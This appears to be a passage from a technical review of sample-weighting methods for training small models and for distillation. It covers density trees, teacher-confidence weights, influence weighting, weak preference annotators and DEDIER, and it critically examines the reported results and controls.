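*Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (Ghose and Ravindran, 2019) describes an earlier method that finds hard regions without a separate teacher. The method first grows a decision tree of unlimited size, called a density tree. Each split is parallel to an axis, so the tree needs many small rectangular leaves to follow a slanted or curved boundary between classes. Small leaves therefore tend to mark the boundaries. A boundary parallel to an axis wouldn't produce small leaves, so the method grows several trees on slightly distorted copies of the data.

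To draw an example, the method picks a level of one of these trees and then a region at that level, favouring small regions. If nearly all the training examples there have the same label, it generates a new point anywhere in the region and gives it that label. Otherwise it draws a real example. The search has eight parameters. Seven are the same as in the later method, except that the mixture describes levels of the tree, and the eighth controls how strongly to favour small regions.

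On the artificial dataset, this method raised the depth-5 tree's F1 from 0.64 to 0.72, less than the 0.77 reached with a teacher. On the real datasets, though, the teacher made little difference to tree students. A boosted-tree teacher did better than density trees in 47% of cases, and a random-forest teacher did better in 55%. Much of the gain for trees may therefore come from searching for a good sample rather than from the teacher's greater accuracy.

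The advantage over density trees looks clearer for linear models, at 73% and 77% of cases, but the density-tree results for these models may be unreliable. Older tables attached to Ghose and Ravindran's oracle paper show that fixing a software bug cut the gains on one RNA dataset from about 50% to about 13%. The same density-tree results appear next to the uncorrected figures.

### The small-model effect

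Training data normally comes from the same distribution as the data the model will face. Ghose and Ravindran argue that this isn't always best for small models. In symbols, they look for

$$q^*_\eta = \arg\max_q \; \mathrm{accuracy}\big(\mathrm{train}(q, \eta),\, p\big)$$

where p is the original distribution, q is the training distribution, η is the size of the student, and train(q, η) is the student that results. The small-model effect is their finding that the best q differs from p up to some size, above which p does equally well.

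The density-tree experiments support this. For decision trees, gains mostly fell to around zero as the trees approached their best unrestricted depth. On the nine datasets where the trees reached that depth, the share of original data chosen by the search also rose towards 100%. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the alternative to the original data included artificial points with guessed labels, and large trees may just do better with real data.

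Ghose and Ravindran explain the effect by distinguishing what a model can represent from what its training algorithm finds. A depth-5 tree can have 32 leaves, but CART, which picks splits without looking ahead, may produce far fewer. Only a larger tree can make up for poor early splits with later ones. Resampling, like weighting, can lead CART to better splits.

The explanation is plausible because there are few other ways for the effect to arise. If training always found the student with the highest possible F1 on the original distribution, no other training distribution could do better. So any gain must come from an imperfect search, a training objective that differs from F1, or limited data.

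One result for linear models supports the idea that the search is imperfect. With boosted trees as the teacher, the gain on the eight-feature RNA dataset was 9% to 16% for models with two to seven terms, but only 0.2% for models with all eight. The algorithm adds features one at a time, so it can choose a poor subset when the model uses fewer than eight.

Looking ahead can't explain the gain for trees of depth 1, because they have a single split and CART already compares every possible split. The gain at depth 1 was 146% for forest types, and density trees achieved 181% on positions from the game Connect Four. The training objective is a more likely cause, because CART chooses splits that separate the classes cleanly, not splits that maximise F1. A single split can predict at most two of the seven forest types, so the average F1 depends heavily on which two it picks. The search tries different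 samples and keeps those that lead to a good F1.

Changes in class balance could explain some other large gains. In the density-tree experiments, Ghose and Ravindran also tested boosted trees as students. With a single round of boosting on seismic recordings of three types of vehicle, the F1 rose by 170% to 0.60, which implies it started at 0.22. A model that always predicted a class making up half the data would get the same starting score. Resampling could help such a model just by making the other classes more common. But class balance can't explain all the large gains, because the motor-fault and letter datasets were already balanced and still showed them.

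A more direct test would use an algorithm that finds the best possible tree of a given size. If the effect occurs because CART chooses each split without looking ahead, learned samples should help such a tree very little. Counting the leaves before and after resampling would also show whether the trees use more of their capacity.

### Better fit or better generalisation?

A later paper, *Data Selection* (Ghose, 2022), presents the approach as a general way to build small models, and one of its experiments suggests that learned samples can improve a student's fit. A decision tree had to explain the groups found by a clustering algorithm, using exactly one leaf per group. The training, validation and test sets were identical because the aim was to describe existing groups rather than predict new data. The learned sample improved CART significantly (p = 0.0000015), so its benefit here can't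 come from less overfitting.

Ghose also describes the improved trees as competitive with a specialised clustering method, citing a p-value of 0.0155 as relatively high. But the difference is significant at the usual 5% threshold.

In the classification experiments, the search could overfit the validation set. With 2,000 validation examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and the highest of thousands of noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. The risk is greater for datasets with many classes, such as the letters dataset, which has only about 77 validation examples per class. Averaging three students per setting reduces the noise, and with only seven parameters, the search can't single out individual examples as it could with thousands of separate weights.

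The separate test set keeps this luck from inflating the test scores directly. But the published gains are never negative, so readers can't tell whether the method ever lowered a test score. Ghose and Ravindran justify a minimum of zero by pointing out that the search can always choose the original data. This keeps the validation score from falling, but a mixture that does better on validation data can still do worse on new data. If they recorded such losses as zero, the average gains are too high.

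The search method also gets many more attempts than ordinary training. A fairer control would run the same search with the teacher's scores shuffled among the examples. This control would still choose the best of many random samples, so any advantage of the real scores over the shuffled ones would show the value of knowing which examples are hard.

### Cost and relevance to small networks

The method trains its teacher once but its student thousands of times. The density-tree experiments with decision trees used 3,000 trials, each with three students, so finding one tree took 9,000 training runs. Linear models on data with more than two classes used only 1,000 trials, but the letter dataset needs 26 linear classifiers per student, or 78,000 in total. This is practical for models that train in a fraction of a second, but 9,000 runs of a small neural network that takes ten minutes to train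 would take about two months on one machine. Ghose notes that there is no widely accepted rule for when to stop such a search, and chose the number of trials for each task by limited trial and error.

None of these students was a neural network trained by gradient descent. The closest, in Ghose's later experiments, was a radial basis function network, which classifies an example by its similarity to between 20 and 200 stored examples. The search chose which examples to store, and linear regression set their weights. This worked significantly better than storing the centres of clusters. Of three more specialised methods, one did better than the search, one about as well and one worse. But the chosen examples became part of the model, so we can learn little from this result about how to weight the training data of an ordinary network.

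The explanation based on greedy training may not apply to networks either. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's parameters together and can revise earlier changes, whereas CART never reconsiders a split. But gradient descent can still miss the best network of a given size, and it usually minimises cross-entropy rather than the score that matters to the user. A learned sample may therefore still help, though how much has to be measured on networks.

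An engineer could easily reuse parts of the method by replacing a teacher's bunched-up confidences with their ranks, then comparing a handful of mixtures on validation data instead of thousands. For models with differentiable losses, Ghose proposes an approach that needs less computation. It learns a weight for each example by bilevel optimisation, in which an inner step trains the student and an outer step adjusts the weights to improve its held-out performance. Ren and colleagues' reweighting method approximates this during a single training run, but it learns weights for individual examples rather than a few parameters, so it can more easily overfit the validation set.

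## Teacher confidence as a weight in distillation

Most of the methods so far train the student on ordinary labels and use the teacher to weight the examples. Distillation trains on the teacher's probabilities instead, but it also weights examples implicitly, because examples tend to produce larger gradients when the teacher is confident about them. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) asked whether this weighting could explain why distillation works. If it did, one weight per example would be nearly as useful as the full soft labels.

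### The weight inside the gradient

Recall that with cross-entropy, the gradient on a class's score is the student's probability minus the target. If q stands for the student's probabilities, p for the teacher's and c for the correct class, the gradient for the correct class is

$$q_c - 1 \;\;\text{(ordinary label)} \qquad\qquad q_c - p_c \;\;\text{(soft label)}$$

With soft labels, the gradients for the incorrect classes carry the teacher's information about which wrong answers are nearly right, often called dark knowledge. The teacher contributes only its confidence in the label to the gradient for the correct class.

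Furlanello and colleagues noticed that this second part resembles ordinary training with each example weighted by the teacher's confidence. Suppose there are 100 classes, the untrained student gives the correct one a probability of 0.01, and the teacher gives it 0.7. The soft-label gradient is then −0.69, and the ordinary gradient multiplied by 0.7 is −0.693. The resemblance fades as the student learns. When the student's probability reaches 0.6, the soft-label gradient is −0.1 and the weighted one is −0.28. At 0.7, they are 0 and −0.21.

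Dividing the soft-label gradient by the ordinary one gives the weight that distillation effectively applies to the correct class:

$$\frac{q_c - p_c}{q_c - 1} = \frac{p_c - q_c}{1 - q_c}$$

This weight equals the teacher's confidence only when the student's confidence is zero. When the student's confidence is 0.6, a teacher confidence of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.25, and a teacher confidence of 0.9 gives 0.75. If the student is more confident than the teacher, the weight is negative and training lowers the student's confidence, which an ordinary sample weight cannot do. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) analyses the same kind of rescaling and finds that the factor is larger on average when the teacher is more confident in the correct class. With only two classes, the gradient for the wrong class is the negative of the gradient for the correct one, so distillation only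 rescales the gradient.

### Two tests with students as large as their teachers

To separate the two parts, Furlanello and colleagues trained image classifiers in two unusual ways. One used ordinary labels and weighted each example by the teacher's highest probability:

$$w_i = \frac{b \,\max_k p_{ik}}{\sum_{j=1}^{b} \max_k p_{jk}}$$

where b is the number of examples in the batch. The weights average one, so they don't change the effective learning rate. Like entropy-based weights, they ignore the label.

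The other test kept the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. If the teacher gives a photograph 0.7 for horse, 0.25 for deer and 0.05 for dog, the student might instead train on 0.7 for horse, 0.05 for deer and 0.25 for dog. The target is as soft as before, but it no longer shows which classes are similar.

The table gives test errors on CIFAR-100 in per cent. The networks are DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers, and each student has the same design as its teacher.

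| Parameters | Teacher | Soft labels | Confidence weights | Shuffled soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

Each teacher is the same network trained on ordinary labels, so its error is the baseline. Soft labels reduced error by 1.0 points on average, shuffled soft labels by 0.4 and confidence weights by 0.1. Furlanello and colleagues write that confidence weights improved three of the four models, but in their results two improved, one stayed the same and one got worse.

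Even the two improvements could be due to chance. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second set of students on the same teachers' soft labels with different random seeds, and the smallest network's error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%. That difference of 0.66 points is larger than any improvement from confidence weights.

The weights may also have been nearly uniform. Furlanello and colleagues mention that their teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR images used to train both teachers and students, so the teacher's highest probability was probably close to one for most images. Because the students were as large as their teachers, the results can't show whether a small student benefits from using less of its capacity on hard examples.

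### Shuffled and random weights

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, repeated both tests with smaller students and added a control that the studies of ProfWeight and SRatio lack. They computed the same confidence weights but shuffled them among the examples in each batch. Shuffling preserves the weights' average and spread but removes any connection between an example's weight and the teacher's confidence on it. In another variant, they drew each weight at random between 0.5 and 1, independently of the teacher.

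The teacher was a network with ten convolutional layers and 90.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The students had eight and six convolutional layers. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Training | 8 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 86.86 (±0.30) | 85.18 (±0.32) |
| Confidence weights | 87.03 (±0.26) | 85.65 (±0.38) |
| Confidence weights, shuffled among examples | 87.41 (±0.32) | 85.74 (±0.33) |
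| Random weights | 87.22 (±0.17) | 85.25 (±0.31) |
| Soft labels, shuffled among other classes | 87.73 (±0.37) | 86.30 (±0.42) |
| Soft labels | 88.48 (±0.33) | 86.55 (±0.32) |

Weighting examples by the teacher's confidence did slightly better than ordinary training, but assigning those weights to the wrong examples did at least as well. Gu and colleagues conclude that the teacher's confidence is not one of the reasons distillation works. They suggest that uneven weights of any kind may help the optimiser escape saddle points, where the gradient is close to zero although the loss could still fall.

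With five runs per method and a standard deviation of about 0.3, two averages need to differ by about 0.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The eight-layer student's gain of 0.17 from confidence weights is well below that. Shuffling the weights among examples raised its score by a further 0.38, which is slightly too little to show that wrong assignments are better than right ones. The runs do limit how much the right assignment could have helped. The 95% confidence interval for its benefit over shuffling is −0.8 to 0.05 points for the eight-layer student and −0.6 to 0.4 for the six-layer one. By comparison, soft labels gained 1.6 and 1.4 points over ordinary training. Reliably detecting a true benefit of 0.2 points would take about 35 runs of each method.

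Comparing weighted training only with unweighted training therefore can't show that a gain comes from the teacher's judgement, since some of it may come from uneven weights alone. In the ProfWeight experiments on CIFAR-10, last-layer weights gave a gain of two to three points, much more than shuffled or random weights achieved here. Uneven weights alone are unlikely to explain all of that gain, but without a shuffled control we can't tell how much they explain.

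Gu and colleagues' control is also weak because it shuffles weights within each batch. Each example gets a new weight every time it comes up, so over 160 passes through the data all examples count about equally. The changing weights also add noise from step to step, which real confidence weights don't. Shuffling the weights once and keeping them for the whole run would be a closer match. The experiment also tests the teacher's highest probability, apparently on the images it was trained on. A teacher's confidence in the given labels of new images could be more informative.

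The other classes matter more in both studies. Shuffled soft labels produced 54% of the full gain from distillation for the eight-layer student and 82% for the six-layer one. Gu and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which moves a little probability, often 10%, from the correct class to all the others to prevent overconfidence. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) tested the comparison on four text-classification tasks. In most settings, distillation and label smoothing pushed the student's confidence in opposite directions, and a small student of a larger teacher nearly always became more confident than it would after ordinary training. So preventing overconfidence can't be the general explanation, although it may still apply to Gu and colleagues' image networks.

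### When the teacher supplies the labels

Confidence is more obviously useful when the teacher also provides the labels, because a low-confidence label may be wrong. Companies often have a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one, so they train a teacher on the first and use it to label the second for the student.

Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, derive a weight for this case. Let ℓ be the student's loss on an example's true label, and suppose the teacher gives a wrong label with probability p. Let d, the distortion, be the student's loss on that wrong label divided by its loss on the true one. The average loss with the teacher's labels is then

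$$(1-p)\,\ell + p\,d\,\ell = \ell\,\big(1 + p(d-1)\big)$$

so this weight makes it equal to the true loss on average:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + p(d-1)}$$

If the teacher is certainly right, the weight is one. Suppose the teacher is wrong 40% of the time on such examples, and the student assigns probability 0.6 to the true class and 0.05 to the teacher's wrong class. The student's loss is 0.51 on the true label and 3.00 on the teacher's, so the distortion, the ratio of the second to the first, is 5.9 and the weight is 0.34. If the student shares the teacher's mistake, the distortion is below one and the formula gives a weight above one. Iliopoulos and colleagues cap weights at one so that the student doesn't train harder on an error both models make.

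Neither p nor d is known for an unlabelled example, so they estimate both from a small labelled validation set that the teacher hasn't trained on:

1. For each validation example, record the teacher's confidence and the student's, whether the teacher is wrong, and the distortion.
2. For each unlabelled example, find the validation examples with the most similar pair of confidences, 23 of them for a validation set of 2,000.
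3. Average their error rates and distortions, and put the averages into the formula.

Confidence here means the gap between a model's two highest probabilities, or the entropy of its output. The method uses the validation set to measure how often the teacher is wrong at each level of confidence, so neither model needs to be calibrated.

The published procedure produces milder weights than the formula. It records a distortion of one whenever the teacher is right and includes those examples in the average, so the error rate in effect enters the calculation twice. If the teacher is wrong on four of ten neighbours, with a distortion of 5.9 each, the average distortion is about 3 and the weight is 0.56 instead of 0.34. Implementers should follow the pseudocode in the appendix, because the main text reverses the coding of right and wrong answers.

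The theory also requires the weights to change along with the student for the correction to hold at every stage of training, but the main experiments compute them only once. A fixed weight shrinks an example's gradient without changing its direction, so if a teacher is wrong 40% of the time, 40% of the labels behind those gradients are still wrong. Fixed weights can, however, shift influence towards examples with more reliable labels. *SLaM* (2023) instead mixes the student's prediction with other likely classes before comparing it with the teacher's label, so the student can have a low loss on a wrong label without predicting it.

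The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, or ten for ImageNet. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Teacher | Unweighted student | Weighted student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7,500 | 87.31 | 89.89 | 90.41 |
| SVHN | 17,500 | 91.32 | 92.45 | 92.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,500 | 67.17 | 68.27 | 69.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17,500 | 78.46 | 77.92 | 78.34 |
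| CIFAR-100 | 7,500 | 44.10 | 46.29 | 46.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17,500 | 62.17 | 62.79 | 62.86 |
| ImageNet | 64,058 | 36.74 | 38.44 | 38.60 |
| ImageNet | 128,116 | 51.88 | 53.43 | 53.59 |

Weighting helped in every comparison, including others on a set of celebrity faces, but always by less than a point. The ImageNet gains are only about 0.16 points, but that is well outside the variation between runs. Part of the advantage may come from the validation labels, which the unweighted student doesn't seem to have used. Those labels might help more as training data. On CIFAR-10, increasing the labelled set from 7,500 to 10,000 images raised the unweighted student's accuracy by 4.2 points, while weighting, which needed 2,000 labelled images, raised it by 0.7. The larger set also improved the teacher, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but someone with 2,000 spare labels should probably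 try training on them first.

Tuning the temperature also reduces the gain from weighting. In a test on CIFAR-100, the best weighted student reached 57.80% accuracy and the best unweighted one 57.54%, both at a temperature of 2. The same test supports the earlier doubts about ProfWeight's distillation baseline, since a temperature of 0.5 lowered the unweighted student's accuracy by about a point.

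Iliopoulos and colleagues also compared their weights with fidelity weighting, which uses only the teacher's output, giving less weight to examples where its entropy is high. Their method scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and about the same on CIFAR-100. They recomputed their weights after every pass through the CIFAR-10 data, which may account for some of the difference. Multiplying the two sets of weights improved the CIFAR-10 result by up to another point, as one might expect if the original weights were too mild.

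### Weights based on held-out performance

A teacher can be right and confident for reasons the student can't use. Xie (2026), in *Dynamic Influence-Weighted Distillation for Single-IMU Activity Recognition*, studies an extreme case. The teacher recognises exercises from motion sensors on both arms and both legs, while the student, a network with 80,915 parameters, has only the right-arm sensor. If the teacher identifies an exercise from leg movement, its confidence is a poor guide to whether the student can learn from that example.

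Xie therefore weights each example by whether imitating the teacher on it seems to improve the student's predictions for other people. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the student and update it once with ordinary distillation.
2. Measure the copy's loss on labelled data from three participants kept out of normal training, and find the direction g in which that loss rises fastest.
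3. Move the real student's parameters a small distance ξ along g and then against it, and record each example's distillation loss at both points.
4. Give the example a weight based on the difference, and carry out the real update.

If θ stands for the student's parameters, the influence of example i and its weight are

$$I_i = \frac{\ell_i(\theta + \xi g) - \ell_i(\theta - \xi g)}{2\xi}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\max(0, I_i)}{\max_j I_j}$$

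apart from a small threshold for rounding errors. A positive influence means that the example's distillation loss and the held-out loss fall together. If no example in the batch has a positive influence, all the weights are zero. Xie computes separate weights for matching the teacher's probabilities and for matching its internal features, and leaves the loss on the ordinary labels alone. Ren and colleagues use held-out gradients in a similar way, but to weight the labels themselves.

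The data came from 22 people doing 18 exercises, and Xie always tested on people the student hadn't trained on. The student's F1 was 56.2% with ordinary labels, 57.2% with unweighted distillation and 63.8% with influence weights. The teacher's F1 was 70.5%. Influence weights did better than unweighted distillation for 20 of the 22 people.

One control gave every example the average weight from the full method. It reached 59.9%, so weaker distillation explains some of the gain but not most of it. Another control, which computed individual weights once and never updated them, reached 62.5%. Xie didn't shuffle the weights among examples, so the experiment doesn't rule out the effect that Gu and colleagues found. A more basic problem, which Xie acknowledges, is that only the influence method uses labels from the three held-out participants, who add 16% to 20% to the labelled data. Training the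 other students on these participants' data too would show how much of the gain comes from the weights. All the results use a single random seed.

Agreement with held-out gradients isn't always a good guide. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) applies a related measure to choosing a teacher for a language model with about a billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. The match between the gradients of a teacher's data and those of human-written solutions had little correlation with the student's performance after training. Choosing a teacher is a different task from weighting examples, but both uses of the measure assume that a gradient taken at one moment predicts the result of a whole training run.

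### A weak annotator for a stronger model

The scoring model can also be much smaller than the model it helps to train. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) trains language models on preferences, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. A small annotator of 125 million or 500 million parameters is first trained on human preferences for 30% of the pairs. It then labels the other 70%, and those labels are used to train a model of 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

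The annotator gives each response a score s. If P is the probability it assigns to its preferred response being the better one, the weight of the pair is

$$w = 2P - 1, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

where s₁ is the higher score. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a difference of 2 gives 0.76. In the main experiments, this weight multiplies the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response more than a frozen copy of the original model does.

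At the first step, this weighting is identical to distillation with soft labels. Let m measure how much more the model favours the preferred response than the frozen copy does, and let σ(m) be the corresponding probability. The gradients are

$$-(2P-1)\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big) \;\;\text{(weighted)} \qquad\qquad \sigma(m) - P \;\;\text{(soft label)}$$

At the start of training, m is zero and σ(m) is one half, so both gradients equal ½ − P. They then diverge, because the soft-label gradient reaches zero when the model is as confident as the annotator, while the weighted gradient continues to increase the model's confidence. Training on the annotator's soft labels would therefore be an informative comparison, but the main baselines use human labels or the annotator's unweighted labels.

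Afzali and colleagues measure success by how often a separate reward model scores the trained model's response higher than the same model's response before preference training. The table shows averages over three versions of a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The annotator has 125 million parameters in the first column and 500 million in the second.

| Labels used | 1.3-billion model | 7-billion model |
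|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Annotator, unweighted | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Annotator, most confident 30% only | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Annotator, weighted by confidence | 71.8% | 72.7% |

Weighting beat both human labels and selection, even though the annotators agreed with the human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. A smaller total loss is unlikely to explain the gain, because the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels uniform rescaling of the gradients. But the size of the gain is uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on human labels scores 61.8% in one published table and 71.1% in another, for what appears to be the same setup, so the weighted score of 75.2% is ahead by either 13.4 or 4.1 points. Most results come from single training runs, and the published standard deviations measure variation across parts of the test set, not across repeated runs. This work also lacks a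 control with shuffled weights.

In a wider comparison, Afzali and colleagues found that small and medium-sized models gained most. On the combined dataset, their method beat an earlier method that used a weak annotator by 7.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but trailed it by 0.8 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because their method also had a better annotator. The earlier method's annotators agreed with human labels only 52% to 57% of the time.

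The annotator can also be confident without good reason. In one example, a user wants to avoid paying taxes and both responses are about downloading something, yet the weight is 0.9999. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled part of the annotator's training data to favour harmful responses, the trained model became more harmful, with or without weighting.

The confidence weights stopped helping when the model generated its own responses during training and the annotator judged those instead. A 3-billion-parameter model then scored 55.1% with weights and 56.3% without, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model judged the responses. The new responses differed from the ones the annotator had learned from, so its confidence no longer reliably indicated that its labels were right.

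## Raising the weight of examples that early layers get confidently wrong

*Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) presents DEDIER (debiased distillation using early readouts), a method designed for students that rely on misleading cues. DEDIER finds examples that the student's own early layers get wrong and makes the student follow the teacher more closely on them. This is almost the reverse of ProfWeight, which lowers the weight of examples that are hard for the teacher's inner layers.

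### Spurious features and worst-group accuracy

A spurious feature is a cue that matches the label in most training examples but not in general. The usual example is the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 95% show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so a model could use only the background and still be right 95% of the time. The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

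Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across these four groups. With ordinary training, a large image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

A student distilled from a teacher that avoids the shortcut doesn't reliably avoid it too. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) found that students were usually more biased than their teachers, especially when they were much smaller. A larger teacher sometimes made this worse, in one comparison widening a very small student's gap between ordinary and deliberately hard test examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

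### The weight formula

DEDIER attaches a small classifier, called the readout, to an early layer of the student. If m is the difference between the readout's two highest probabilities, the weight of an example is

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the readout predicts the label} \\ e^{\beta m^{\alpha}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The parameter β sets the maximum weight, which is about 55 when β is 4. The parameter α controls how much the readout's confidence matters. With β at 4, the weights of two misread examples would be:

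| Margin m | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (confident error) | 54 | 53 | 44 |
| 0.1 (hesitant error) | 50 | 35 | 3.5 |

All weights start at one. After each pass through the data, the method trains the readout for one pass and recalculates the weights. The student's loss on an example is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, w\, \ell_{\text{teacher}}$$

where the second loss measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. The weight therefore controls how strongly the student follows the teacher on that example. It isn't the teacher's judgement of difficulty, because it comes from the student's early layers and the label. Tiwari and colleagues set λ to 1, which removes the ordinary label loss, so the label matters only for deciding whether the readout is wrong.

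Suppose the readout gives a waterbird on land a 95% probability of being a landbird. The margin is then 0.9. With the values chosen for Waterbirds (α = 0.05, β = 4), this image gets 53 times the weight of one the readout classifies correctly.

### Why early errors reveal shortcuts

Early layers tend to learn simple features, and a background is often simpler to recognise than a bird. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed that a spurious feature does harm when it is easier to learn than the feature it accompanies. They trained networks on pairs of stacked images, both of which matched the label, then blanked out the top image for testing. The bottom image showed an item of clothing. When the top image had been a handwritten digit, which is easier to recognise than clothing, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. When it had been a photograph of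 a vehicle, which is harder, accuracy stayed at 99% because the network had learned to use the clothing.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a student on Waterbirds for a single pass and added a linear readout to each layer. The early readouts misclassified nearly all the images from the groups that break the pattern, while the final layer got many of them right. But only about 10% to 20% of the images the early readouts misclassified came from these groups. The formula includes the margin because the readouts were more confident in their errors on these groups than in their other errors.

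The average weights during training show how much the method changes the emphasis on different examples when training the student. The group names here follow Sagawa and colleagues because Tiwari and colleagues' tables appear to swap the two types of bird.

| Group | Training images | Mean weight | Share of images | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3.2 | 73% | 35% |
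| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 10.6 | 22% | 35% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 39.1 | 4% | 22% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49.0 | 1% | 8% |

Images that break the pattern make up 5% of the data but receive about 31% of the total weight. The share of waterbirds also rises, from 23% to 43%, so some of the benefit may come from balancing the two classes.

### Results

The image experiments used a ResNet-50 teacher (about 25 million parameters) and a ResNet-18 student (about 11 million). The text experiments used a BERT teacher (110 million) and a DistilBERT student (66 million). The teachers were trained with Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the loss on the worst group. DEDIER doesn't need group labels for the student's training examples, but Group DRO needs them to train the teacher, and Tiwari and colleagues also used group labels on validation data to tune DEDIER.

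The table compares DEDIER with several alternatives. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with a fixed, larger weight on the examples the first got wrong. DeTT, from *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023), copies the teacher's last layer into the student and trains the student's other layers to match the teacher's internal features. It also gives extra weight to examples that another model got wrong. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

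| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.6 / 91.4 | 92.7 / 90.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 | 86.1 / 76.7 |
| Ordinary training | 75.0 / 33.8 | 95.9 / 44.1 | 50.7 / 14.1 | 91.0 / 57.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 / 80.5 | 86.4 / 77.8 | 55.1 / 25.2 | 84.0 / 60.0 |
| Group DRO | 87.0 / 81.1 | 93.0 / 86.4 | 50.7 / 47.5 | 82.2 / 77.3 |
| Distillation with labels | 87.9 / 67.9 | 95.6 / 62.0 | 57.5 / 46.2 | 87.5 / 69.1 |
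| Distillation without labels | 88.6 / 84.9 | 93.7 / 84.4 | 57.3 / 51.0 | 85.0 / 74.0 |
| DeTT | 90.1 / 87.5 | 92.8 / 89.5 | 78.9 / 77.9 | 86.7 / 75.0 |
| DEDIER | 92.1 / 89.8 | 93.2 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 78.9 | 84.4 / 78.3 |

In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of identity groups are misleading. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict how two sentences relate logically, and words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction.

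DEDIER had the best worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, but its weights account for only part of its lead. On Waterbirds, removing the labels from ordinary distillation raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, and DEDIER added another 4.9 points.

A fixed weight also achieves much of the remaining gain. Lee and Lee distilled without labels, giving a weight of 50 to the examples that a separate model got wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. DEDIER beats this simpler method by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and by 0.5 on CelebA, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. The Waterbirds comparison slightly favours DEDIER, because its teacher's worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points higher.

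The readout's confidence seems to matter less than whether its prediction is wrong. With α at 0.01, all the examples the readout gets wrong have nearly the same weight, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.3%, the same as with α at 0.05 in that test. Across eight combinations of α and β, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 90.8%. Reading an early layer did help, as Tiwari and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy tended to fall when they moved the readout deeper.

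The MultiNLI gains are probably exaggerated. DistilBERT's average accuracy of 50.7% is very low, and a later experiment with the same model, described below, reached about 83%. Most of the competing results appear to come from Lee and Lee's experiments, so Tiwari and colleagues may not have tuned those methods themselves. They also write that DEDIER had higher average accuracy than the other distillation methods on three of the four datasets, but the table supports this only for Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

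Knowing the groups doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave more weight in the distillation loss to groups on which the student was doing badly. With the same two image networks, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.0% to 81.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.2% to 86.6%. Their teacher was weaker than DEDIER's, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.8%.

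### Why averaging probes does the opposite

Suppose three probes, from early to late, assign the label "waterbird" probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 for a waterbird on land. ProfWeight averages these to get a weight of 0.42. A typical landbird on land, whose correct label has probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, gets a weight of 0.97. If DEDIER's readout produced the same outputs as the first probe, DEDIER would give the waterbird a weight of 53 and the landbird a weight of 1.

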